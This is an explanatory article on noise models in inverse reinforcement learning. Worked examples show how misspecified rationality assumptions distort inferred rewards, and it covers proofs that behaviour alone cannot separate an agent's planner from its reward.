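# Noise models of rationality in goal inference, and what it costs to get them wrong

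## How goals are inferred from behaviour and what the noise term assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action to represent what the agent wants. The method reverses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had by then worked for decades on a closely related problem, discrete choice. Biologists use these methods to study animals, and engineers use them to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Some researchers hope to use them to learn what people actually want.

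Behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. A driver who takes the longer of two roads may enjoy the view, may have forgotten that the shorter road exists, or may have turned without thinking. To infer the goal from the action, an observer needs a rule for how goals produce actions, called the behavioural model. The agent's planner is the way it actually turns its reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The behavioural model is the observer's guess at the planner, and misspecification is the difference between the two.

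### A driver in a town of one-way streets

In this example, a driver leaves home each morning in a town where every street runs one way. Each junction is a state, and each street leading out of it is an action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how the driver behaves. If the driver wants only to reach the bakery, arriving there earns a reward of 10 and every other step earns 0.

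Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward collected on the first step counts in full, on the second step at 0.9 of its size, and on the third at 0.81. Three streets leave the driver's home. The High Street reaches the bakery in three blocks, the river road in four and the back lane in six. The routes are therefore worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.10, 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, respectively.

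These three figures are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action there. It depends on what the agent does next, and the optimal Q-value, written Q\*, assumes the best possible choices from then on:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and R is the reward function. The expectation matters when the same action can lead to different states, such as when a drawbridge is sometimes up.

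### From an action to a probability over goals

One morning an observer who does not know the reward function sees the driver take the river road. Bayes' rule gives the form of the inference:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer believed about the driver's goals beforehand. The factor before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of this behaviour if the driver had that goal. A reward function gives this probability only when combined with an assumption about how the driver acts on it, so the likelihood is the behavioural model. If two observers with the same prior and the same data reach different conclusions, it is because they assume different models.

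The observer thinks the driver has one of two goals, each equally probable. Under the first, the driver wants only the bakery, as above. Under the second, the driver also enjoys the water, so the first block of the river road earns an extra 2. The river road is then worth 9.29 and becomes the best choice.

### The three standard models

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three behavioural models behind most of the field's algorithms. The oldest is optimality, which assumes that the agent takes only actions with the highest Q\*. Under that assumption, a driver who wants only to reach the bakery never takes the river road, so a single trip along it proves that the driver likes the view.

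Boltzmann rationality softens this. Every action has some probability, and better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′ available in s

This function is the softmax. The rationality coefficient β sets how random the agent is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Some papers call β a temperature, but it acts as an inverse temperature because a higher value means less noise. At β = 1, the three exponentials for the driver who wants only the bakery are about 3,294, 1,466 and 367. Dividing each by their sum gives the middle column of probabilities below.

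| Street | Q\* | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | 8.10 | 50.0% | 64.3% | 98.3% |
| River road | 7.29 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Back lane | 5.90 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 0.002% |

Repeating the calculation for the driver who likes the view, then applying Bayes' rule, shows how much evidence one trip along the river provides. The trip raises the probability that the driver likes the view from 50% to 63% at β = 0.5, to 72% at β = 1, and to 98% at β = 5. So β also determines how much weight the observer gives each action as evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier papers often omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb.

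Maximum causal entropy is the third model. The agent maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

expected value of Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy π in that state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α is the weight on the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum is again a softmax, with 1/α in place of β, but over a "soft" Q-value. Q\* uses the maximum over the next actions, while the soft version uses α · log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α), so all the good options in a state add to its value, not only the best one.

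The two softmax models therefore treat future actions differently. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes errors now but values each action as though it will make none later, while the soft Q-value accounts for later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if no connection fails. A traveller who knows they are prone to mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures this reasoning.

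Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a clearer example. Three routes with equal reward lead from A to B. One has its own road, and the other two share a first road before dividing. Applying Boltzmann rationality at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, although the traveller has no reason to prefer any of them. With α = 1 and no discounting, the soft Q-value of the shared road is log 2 higher than that of the separate road. The traveller is therefore twice as likely to take the shared road, and each route has a probability of one third.

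In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The most likely route under their model overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of its distance, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger application from 2024, which used 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The 2008 version was exact only where actions have certain outcomes. Elsewhere it treated the randomness of the world as if it were the agent's own, which made the modelled agent risk-seeking. The causal form of 2010 corrected this, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the goal-inference problem.

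### What stays ambiguous even with the right model

Some differences between reward functions never show in behaviour. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every step, including those after the driver has arrived, raises every Q-value by 10 and changes no choice. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone fixes only the product of β and the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also define potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for any function Φ of the state. This moves reward earlier or later along a route and lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. Identifiability, the property that unlimited data leave only one answer, therefore usually means one *class* of equivalent answers. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the town stays the same, but Rawat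 and Rust warn that rewards which fit equally well on one road map can predict different behaviour on another.

### Where the exponential came from

The formula is older than machine learning. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a fixed weight. Economists call this rule the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats the two as equivalent. Boltzmann rationality is the case where the weight is exp(βQ\*).

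The economist Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a working tool for predicting travel. In a memoir for Access Magazine, McFadden describes forecasting the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast gave it about 15% of work trips, McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. These errors cancelled in the total, so an accurate passenger forecast doesn't show that a model has inferred people's preferences correctly.

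In McFadden's derivation, each traveller picks the best option without error, but the value of an option depends partly on things the observer cannot see, such as a bad knee or a liking for a certain bus driver. The value of an action is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where the hidden parts ε are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with scale σ. The probability that action a has the highest value is then exactly exp(Q(s, a)/σ) divided by the sum of such terms over all available actions, so σ is 1/β. John Rust extended the result to sequences of choices in 1987, and Rawat and Rust show that the resulting model matches maximum causal entropy almost exactly.

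*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) put the exponential into Bayes' rule and gave it a different meaning. Its coefficient expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well, so a departure from the best action is an error. Someone acting on the agent's behalf should respect ε if it is a hidden taste, and therefore part of what the agent wants, but correct it if it is a slip. Both readings give the same probabilities for a single choice, so the data cannot show which is right.

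Researchers had good reason to adopt the formula because it tolerates mistakes. If a model assumes strictly optimal behaviour, one wrong turn rules out the true reward function, and real records may rule out every sensible one. Under a softmax, the wrong turn only counts as evidence against the true goal, and later trips can outweigh it. Ziebart and colleagues had noisy GPS traces from imperfect drivers, which a method that required one route to be clearly best could not handle. The formula is also convenient. Ramachandran and Amir justify their exponential by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with", and Rawat and Rust point out that normally distributed shocks, an equally natural choice, yield no such closed formula. The formula also works for choices between two options, which is how it came to be used in training AI systems on human comparisons.

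### What the formula takes for granted

The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). It doesn't depend on anything else about the actions, such as how hard they are to compare, which one the driver took yesterday, or whether one has a large sign. Two mistakes with the same Q-value are therefore equally likely, and a mistake with a lower Q-value is always less likely than one with a higher Q-value.

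This property lets the observer measure how much an agent wants something. In the table at β = 1, the log of 64.3/28.6 is 0.81, which is the difference between 8.10 and 7.29. If the agent never erred, the observer could learn only the order of its preferences, because their strength is inferred from how often it errs. But if the errors have some other cause, such as a confusing junction, the observer will still infer the strength of the preferences from them and get it wrong.

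Economists noticed early that the predictions depend on how the observer divides up the options. Suppose the town splits the High Street into two identical lanes and the observer lists them as separate actions. At β = 1, the combined share of the High Street rises from 64% to 78% and the river road's falls from 29% to 17%, though nothing the driver cares about has changed. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the underlying property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, "quite unrealistic in many choice situations", and proposed a model in which similar options could have correlated noise.

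The formula also treats each choice as independent of the others. Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that does not change over time or depend on earlier events, and they multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get the probability of the whole record. Suppose the driver takes the river road on twenty mornings in a row. At β = 1, each trip favours the view-lover by a factor of 2.6, and the twenty together do so by more than 200 million to one. But if the driver misread a map on the first morning and has followed the same route ever since, the record contains one mistake, not twenty. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of independent shocks restrictive and attribute its use to the amount of computation the alternatives require.

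For any β above zero, better actions are more likely than worse ones. Lowering β brings the probabilities closer together but never reorders them. With the bakery as the only goal, the river road's share peaks at about 34%, near β = 0.24, so a driver who takes it on 70% of mornings cannot be a noisy bakery-seeker under this model. The model also computes Q-values from the town's real map and the observer's choice of γ, so it treats a driver who believes the High Street is closed as someone who knows it is open and avoids it.

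### Random error and systematic bias

Random errors that lose the same amount of value are equally likely, whatever their direction, and their effect fades as data accumulate. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational, a thousand mornings will bring the observed shares close to those in the table, and the observer can infer the Q-value gaps from them. A systematic bias is a departure from optimal behaviour that recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances. Its effect does not average out over more mornings, and the observer becomes more certain of whatever goal the biased behaviour appears to serve.

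McFadden's travellers are an ordinary example. People respond more strongly to costs they pay out of pocket, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as depreciation of the car, even when the sums are equal. A traveller with this habit will leave the car at home to save a small parking fee, but will drive a long way to save a little time, even though the wear on the car costs more than the parking. Economists and psychologists can include this habit in the behavioural model if they know about it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can adjust only β and the reward function. Since β applies equally to every kind of cost, it cannot represent the habit, so the observer infers a reward function in which the traveller minds losing money to a parking meter more than losing the same amount to wear.

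## Worked calculations of what happens to a bias or a second goal

An observer who can adjust only β and the reward function can account for behaviour the model cannot explain in two ways. Lowering β makes the agent look more erratic than it is, while changing the reward function makes it appear to want something it doesn't. Two calculations show what determines which of these happens. Both involve a choice between two options, where the softmax reduces to one number, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the options' probabilities. Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds equal β times the difference in Q-value.

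### Fitting when every candidate is wrong

Many algorithms fit the model by maximum likelihood. They search for the reward function, and sometimes the β, that makes the recorded choices most probable. Multiplying a hundred probabilities gives a tiny number, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The sum, called the log-likelihood, is never above zero, and a better fit brings it closer to zero.

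Suppose the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and the model gives that action probability m(a). The KL divergence measures how badly m predicts data drawn from p:

KL(p‖m) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / m(a) ]

As the number of observed choices grows, the average log-likelihood per choice converges to −H(p) − KL(p‖m), where p is the distribution of the agent's choices and m is the observer's model. The entropy H(p) is the same for every model, so the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the lowest KL divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a derivation that holds whether or not the true distribution is among the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the estimate still converges to the closest one. The statistician Shalizi, reviewing a monograph by Halbert White on the subject, describes this as settling for the best approximation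 to the truth.

The closest model is closest only in predicting choices, so its reward function may still be wrong. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved the same result for the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax applied to pairs of options, and tested it on artificial data. They built one set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry model could match and another that none could, with the same closest model for both. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were within 0.1 of that shared target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model was right and 6.6 where it was wrong, since more data brought the scores closer to the target without fixing the mismatch between the model and the preferences.

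### A second goal becomes noise

A walker chooses between a short route and a long one on 100 days. On 60 of those days the long route has nothing special, and the walker takes the short route 57 times. On the other 40 the long route has a bakery, and the walker takes the short route 4 times.

An observer who considers only distance fits one weight, for how strongly the walker prefers the short route. The walker took that route 61 times in 100, so the best weight is log(61/39) = 0.45. The log-likelihood is 61 log 0.61 + 39 log 0.39 = −66.9. A coin toss would give −69.3, so by this account the walker barely has a preference.

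Now the observer adds a term for the bakery. On days without a bakery, the log-odds of the short route are log(57/3) = 2.94, which is the weight on a short walk. On bakery days they are log(4/36) = −2.20, so the bakery must be worth 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14. The log-likelihood rises to −24.9.

| | Days | Short walks observed | Distance only | Distance and bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bakery | 60 | 95% | 61% | 95% |
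| Bakery on the long route | 40 | 10% | 61% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | | −66.9 | −24.9 |

The larger model matches both observed shares exactly, so its KL divergence from them is zero. The distance-only model's divergence is the difference between the two log-likelihoods divided by the number of choices, or 42/100 = 0.42 per choice.

The walker has two strong and consistent goals, but the distance-only model makes one of them look like randomness. Behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward, so the observer can read the weight of 0.45 as a weak preference for short walks. An observer who knew the true strength of that preference, 2.94, would instead conclude that β was about 15% of its real value. The mistake matters more when the circumstances change. In a district where every long route has a bakery, the distance-only model predicts that the walker will take the short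 route 61% of the time, while the larger model predicts 10%.

The fitted weight also depends on which days the observer watched. If the walker behaves as before but only 10 days in 100 have a bakery, the weight comes out at 1.86. With 60 bakery days it is −0.24, and the observer concludes that the walker slightly prefers long walks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards fitted to comparisons, which depend on which pairs people compared as well as on what they value. In its three-item example, the fit ranks B above A although A is the best.

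Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses shoppers who want cold drinks on warm days and an observer who has no record of the temperature. If something in the record happens to correlate with temperature, the observer may attribute the preference for cold drinks to that. Otherwise, the observer may become less certain about what shoppers value, or the fitted values of the drinks may move closer together so that noise can more easily change which one a shopper chooses. Steinhardt expects some mixture of these effects in practice.

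### How much goes where

The walker's weight fell from 2.94 to 0.45 for two reasons. First, the bakery was always on the long route, so leaving it out of the model counted directly against short walks. Second, the model treats the bakery's effect as noise, which lowers the weight even when the bakery favours neither route overall. Suppose the bakery is on the short route on 20 of the 40 bakery days. The walker would then take the short route about 79 times in 100, giving a weight of 1.32, which is still less than half its true size.

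Sociologists know this problem from logistic regression, which has the same formula as the two-option softmax. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, an article published online in 2009, gives an approximation that contains both effects:

fitted weight ≈ (w₁ + c·w₂) × √( 3.29 / (3.29 + w₂²·v) )

Here w₁ is the true weight on the included feature and w₂ the true weight on the missing one. The missing feature tends to rise by c when the included one rises by 1, and v is the variance in the missing feature that the included one doesn't explain. The constant 3.29 is the variance of the noise in a logistic model. The bracket is the part of the missing goal that is wrongly counted as reward. The square root is the part wrongly counted as noise, and it always shrinks the weight.

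Mood ran 1,000 simulations with the two features unrelated (c = 0) and a true weight of 1.00 on the included feature. The average estimate was 0.95 when the missing feature's weight was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. The approximation gives 0.67 in the last case, so it somewhat understates the loss. As long as the missing feature is unrelated to the included ones, though, the fit still shows the direction of each preference and which one matters most.

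The same shrinkage occurs in other logit models. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) finds it when the missing influence is independent of the included ones, and warns that the error has no predictable sign when they are correlated. In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) caution against comparing fitted weights between data sets, because each weight also reflects how much behaviour the model left unexplained. In goal inference, a group of people with many goals missing from the model will therefore seem to care less about the goals that are in it.

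### A bias becomes a reward

The next agent is short-sighted. It repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 5 after four steps, with γ = 0.5 and β = 4. Suppose this impatience is a bias, and on reflection the agent would want γ = 0.95. When choosing, the agent values the later reward at 5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.3125. The log-odds of taking the small reward are 4 × (1 − 0.3125) = 2.75, so the agent takes it 94% of the time.

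The observer knows that the immediate reward is worth 1, has the right β, and assumes γ = 0.95. If x is the value the observer infers for the later reward, then 4 × (1 − 0.95⁴x) = 2.75. Since 0.95⁴ is 0.8145, x is about 0.38, less than a tenth of the true value.

Perhaps the trouble is the fixed β. If the observer lets β vary too, many pairs of values fit the record equally well:

| β | 2 | 2.75 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
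|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred worth of the later reward | −0.46 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.19 |

Each pair predicts the 94% exactly. As β grows, the inferred worth approaches but never reaches 1/0.8145 = 1.23. At low values of β, the observer concludes that the later reward has negative worth to the agent. None of the inferred worths in the table is close to 5.

Adding noise cannot explain this bias, because lowering β never makes the worse option more likely than the better one. Suppose the observer knew that the later reward was worth 5 and could adjust only β. With γ = 0.95, that reward is worth 4.07 today, so every positive β predicts that the agent will usually wait. The best fit is then β = 0, which is equivalent to a coin toss and has a log-likelihood of −69.3 per hundred choices, compared with −22.7 for the wrong reward functions in the table. The observer treats the bias as noise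 only if the reward function is held fixed.

Every fit in the table puts the later reward's present value below 1, so a helper using any of them to choose on the agent's behalf would always take the small reward. Judged at γ = 0.95, each such choice has a regret (the reward lost by not following the best policy) of 4.07 − 1 = 3.07. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) covers wrong discount factors in general, and reports that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

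*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if demonstrators are mistaken about the objective itself, the learner makes the same mistake, however many demonstrations it gets. A wrong guess about β does much less harm, since it only rescales the inferred reward function.

So departures from the model tend to lower β when they vary with some circumstance the model omits, and tend to distort the reward function when they always go in the same direction. The example of the walker with 60 bakery days shows that this doesn't always hold.

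### Looking for the error afterwards

An observer who suspects a missing goal can sort the model's errors by circumstance. The distance-only model predicts short walks on 61% of the 40 bakery days, or 24.4, but the walker took 4. If the errors were random, that gap would be more than six standard deviations. On the remaining days the model predicts 36.6 short walks, and the walker took 57. The two errors cancel, so the model matches the total of 61 exactly, and the errors appear only when the two kinds of day are separated. This check requires a record of where the bakeries were.

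The same check finds nothing wrong with the fit to the short-sighted agent. Whether the observer sorts the choices by weekday, weather or time of day, each pile has a predicted share of 94% and, apart from chance, an observed share of 94%. The circumstance that matters is the delay, which never changed. Varying it gives these shares for the small immediate reward:

| Delay of the larger reward | Agent's actual share | Fit to a delay of 4 (β = 4, worth 0.38) | Fit to delays of 1 and 4 (β = 55, worth 1.17) |
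|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.2% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 2 steps | 27% | 93% | 5% |
| 3 steps | 82% | 94% | 50% |
| 4 steps | 94% | 94% | 94% |

One extra delay refutes the estimate of the observer who held β at 4. But an observer who lets β vary can fit both delays exactly, by concluding that the agent is almost fourteen times as precise as it is and values the later reward at 1.17. It takes a third delay to rule out this fit. With three delays, an observer who also let γ vary could recover β, γ and the value of the later reward. The true log-odds at the four delays are −6, −1, 1.5 and 2.75, so the gaps between them are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Each gap is γ times the one before, which gives γ = 0.5.

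*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a fall in β as a sign that the robot cannot represent what the person wants. A robot arm moved cups from a shelf to a table, and it could represent only three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot inferred both β and the reward weights, with the overall size of the weights fixed so that β could not trade off against them. When a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still inferred the right goal, with a moderately high β. When a flawless simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot could not represent, it was left undecided between all its candidate goals, with β at its lowest values.

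The robot could then ask for clarification or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method will sometimes miss a mismatch, because a known goal may explain the person's input fairly well, and the robot will mistake the mismatch for slight noise until it receives more varied input. The short-sighted agent is an even harder case for this method, since a bias that the reward function can explain may leave β as high as before, or raise it.

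### Missing information and long-term plans

Both calculations assume that the observer knows what the agent knew and could do. Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collects cases where this assumption fails. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes full knowledge will infer that the person wanted a walk, and will leave the wish for a drink out of the inferred reward function. The same observer will infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords likes resetting them. If the observer wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action, the person will seem to value not taking it.

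In all of these cases the error points the same way each time, so one would expect it to go into the reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, found a case where the error would not fit into the reward either. They simulated 100 trips by a driver on a small grid who tended to plan as if ice on the road did not exist. They then fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to those trips, supplying the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. The method could adjust β, a separate rate of purely random moves, the discount factor, and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones.

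The best-fitting driver was noisier than the real one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. Giving the fitted driver a liking for ice poorly reproduced the real driver's failure to notice it, because a planner who likes ice still accounts for the risk of skidding. When the available rewards can express only part of a bias, some of the rest has to be fitted as extra noise.

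Steinhardt and Evans also give an example in which an observer mistakes the same bias first for a low reward and then for noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A rational agent without noise would do it on the first day or never, since finishing early is slightly better. The observer fixes the effort of the task at 1 and infers how much Alice values having it done, allowing for an unknown amount of softmax noise. After watching Alice relax for six days, this observer is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When Alice does the work on day nine, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the observer can now explain the whole sequence only by heavy noise. An observer who allows that Alice may overweight immediate effort never becomes confident that she doesn't care about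 finishing.

Long-term plans are difficult in a different way, because the wrong reward function may predict behaviour almost perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal might predict only 98, perhaps because it is wrong about when the person will rest. An observer who chooses by accuracy will pick the wrong goal, and will then expect the person to ignore a short cut when one appears. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour has enough detail to favour the true goal. They reply that, when they wrote, language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than those that included it.

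In the cases so far, the right new circumstance, such as a short cut, a different delay, or a café with its opening hours on the door, would expose the mistake. The hardest case in the post is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment for the addiction worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks, or may expect to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both make accurate predictions across a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss Bob's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical scenarios. People who judge that Bob is addicted rely on what they already know about addiction, which is not in the record of his choices.

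## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate rationality from reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every method has the weakness seen in Bob's case unless it starts from an assumption about the agent's goals or its mistakes. They also argued, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem, although it helps with many other inferences from limited evidence.

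Most methods fix the behavioural model in advance, but Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as unknown too. They write it as a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An agent is then a planner-reward pair (p, R), which is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. A policy here assigns one action to each state, which keeps the notation simple.

The proofs also assume an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every state. Watching the agent longer would teach the observer nothing more, so the only remaining task is to split the policy into rationality and reward.

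### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose Bob smokes on every break at work and never in front of his daughter. Three very different accounts reproduce this policy exactly:

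| Account of Bob | Planner | Reward function | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and likes smoking at work | p_g: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for whatever Bob does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
| Anti-rational, and hates it | −p_g: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for whatever Bob does, 0 for anything else | Stop him smoking at work and have him smoke in front of his daughter |
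| Indifferent, and merely runs the policy | p_π: returns Bob's policy for any reward function | 0 everywhere | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Most people would prefer an account in which Bob values his health above cigarettes but has an addiction that overrides this preference on work breaks, though not at home. However, negating both the planner p and the reward R in that sensible pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. The planner −p treats any reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R). Under the negated pair, Bob wants to be ill, and a helper who believed this would try to ruin his health.

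An observer who uses Boltzmann rationality assumes that β is positive, but no amount of data can show that it is positive rather than negative. In a single choice, behaviour fixes only the product of β and the reward, so β = 1 with one set of rewards gives the same probabilities as β = −1 with every reward reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also put it in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its prior probability:

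P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summing over planners p

Until the observer says which planners are likely, this number has no value, and Bayes' rule cannot start.

### Why watching the agent elsewhere need not help

More observation removes some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can watch it in many environments and use each one to rule out reward functions under which its behaviour would not have been optimal. This works because optimality fixes the planner. When the planner is unknown, a new environment only adds more states to the policy, and the one-line proof still applies to the longer policy. If Bob's employer bans smoking and he switches to nicotine gum, the account in which he is rational still fits once it includes a reward for chewing gum at work, as does the account in which he is indifferent once chewing gum is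 added to his routine.

These proofs are consistent with the previous section's example, in which choices at three different delays revealed the short-sighted agent's β, its γ and the value it placed on the later reward. The observer already knew that the agent discounted at a constant rate and chose by a softmax, so it only had to find those three numbers. Without that knowledge, it could have explained the same choices with any reward function by assuming a planner with a separate rule for each delay.

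Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses the same problem in a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. Researchers usually judge a model of behaviour by how well it predicts, but the lookup table already contains every prediction. A perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to imitation, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a helper needs to know which actions are mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

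The policy that maximizes the reward function R_π, for example, is Bob's own, so a helper who adopts R_π has only learned to copy Bob.

In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer objected that people usually use inverse reinforcement learning to mimic an expert, and that existing methods do this well enough without recovering the true reward function. Skalse and Abate similarly consider a wrong reward function tolerable when the aim is imitation, but not when it is to find out what someone wants. Christiano also accepts that a simple error model can work in a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

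### Half of the worst possible regret

A theorem about a different problem gives reason to doubt that an observer who cannot identify the reward function can find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every candidate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the reading is a fault or the shower really is the best place in the house. It cannot safely fall back on baking cakes either, because the reading for cakes might be the corrupt one.

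"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The proof pairs each possible world with its reverse. Suppose a task lasts ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and that the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0. In the reversed world, a step worth r is worth 1 − r, and the corruption is reversed so that the robot sees exactly the same readings. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards add up to 10. If it earns 7 in one world, it earns 3 in the other, so its regrets are 3 and 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

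In goal inference, Bob's policy replaces the sensor reading and his planner replaces the corruption. Any reward function and its opposite are compatible with what he does, so whatever the helper chooses, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under one of the two. The NIPS reviewer who knew the earlier theorem thought that applying it to goal inference took little work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their simplicity result instead.

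*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem, with regret measured as a share of the attainable value. If the true reward might be for being in either of two states, a cautious agent can do no better than alternate between them, losing half of the attainable value either way.

These are worst-case results, and they do not account for how plausible each reward function is. An observer who thinks it very unlikely that Bob wants to be ill can expect much less regret than the bound. The theorem shows only that this confidence must come from something other than Bob's behaviour.

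Everitt and colleagues base all their positive results on two assumptions: some states are certainly free of corruption, and only a limited number of the others are corrupt. For Bob, the counterpart of the uncorrupted states would be a set of situations in which the observer already knows that he acts on what he really wants. Even under these two assumptions, two natural Bayesian agents could suffer nearly the maximum regret in environments that Everitt and colleagues had deliberately made easy.

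### The argument about simplicity

Results of this kind are common and often harmless. For example, any finite record of sunrises is compatible with any prediction about tomorrow, but scientists choose between predictions by preferring the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference would pick out the sensible account of Bob.

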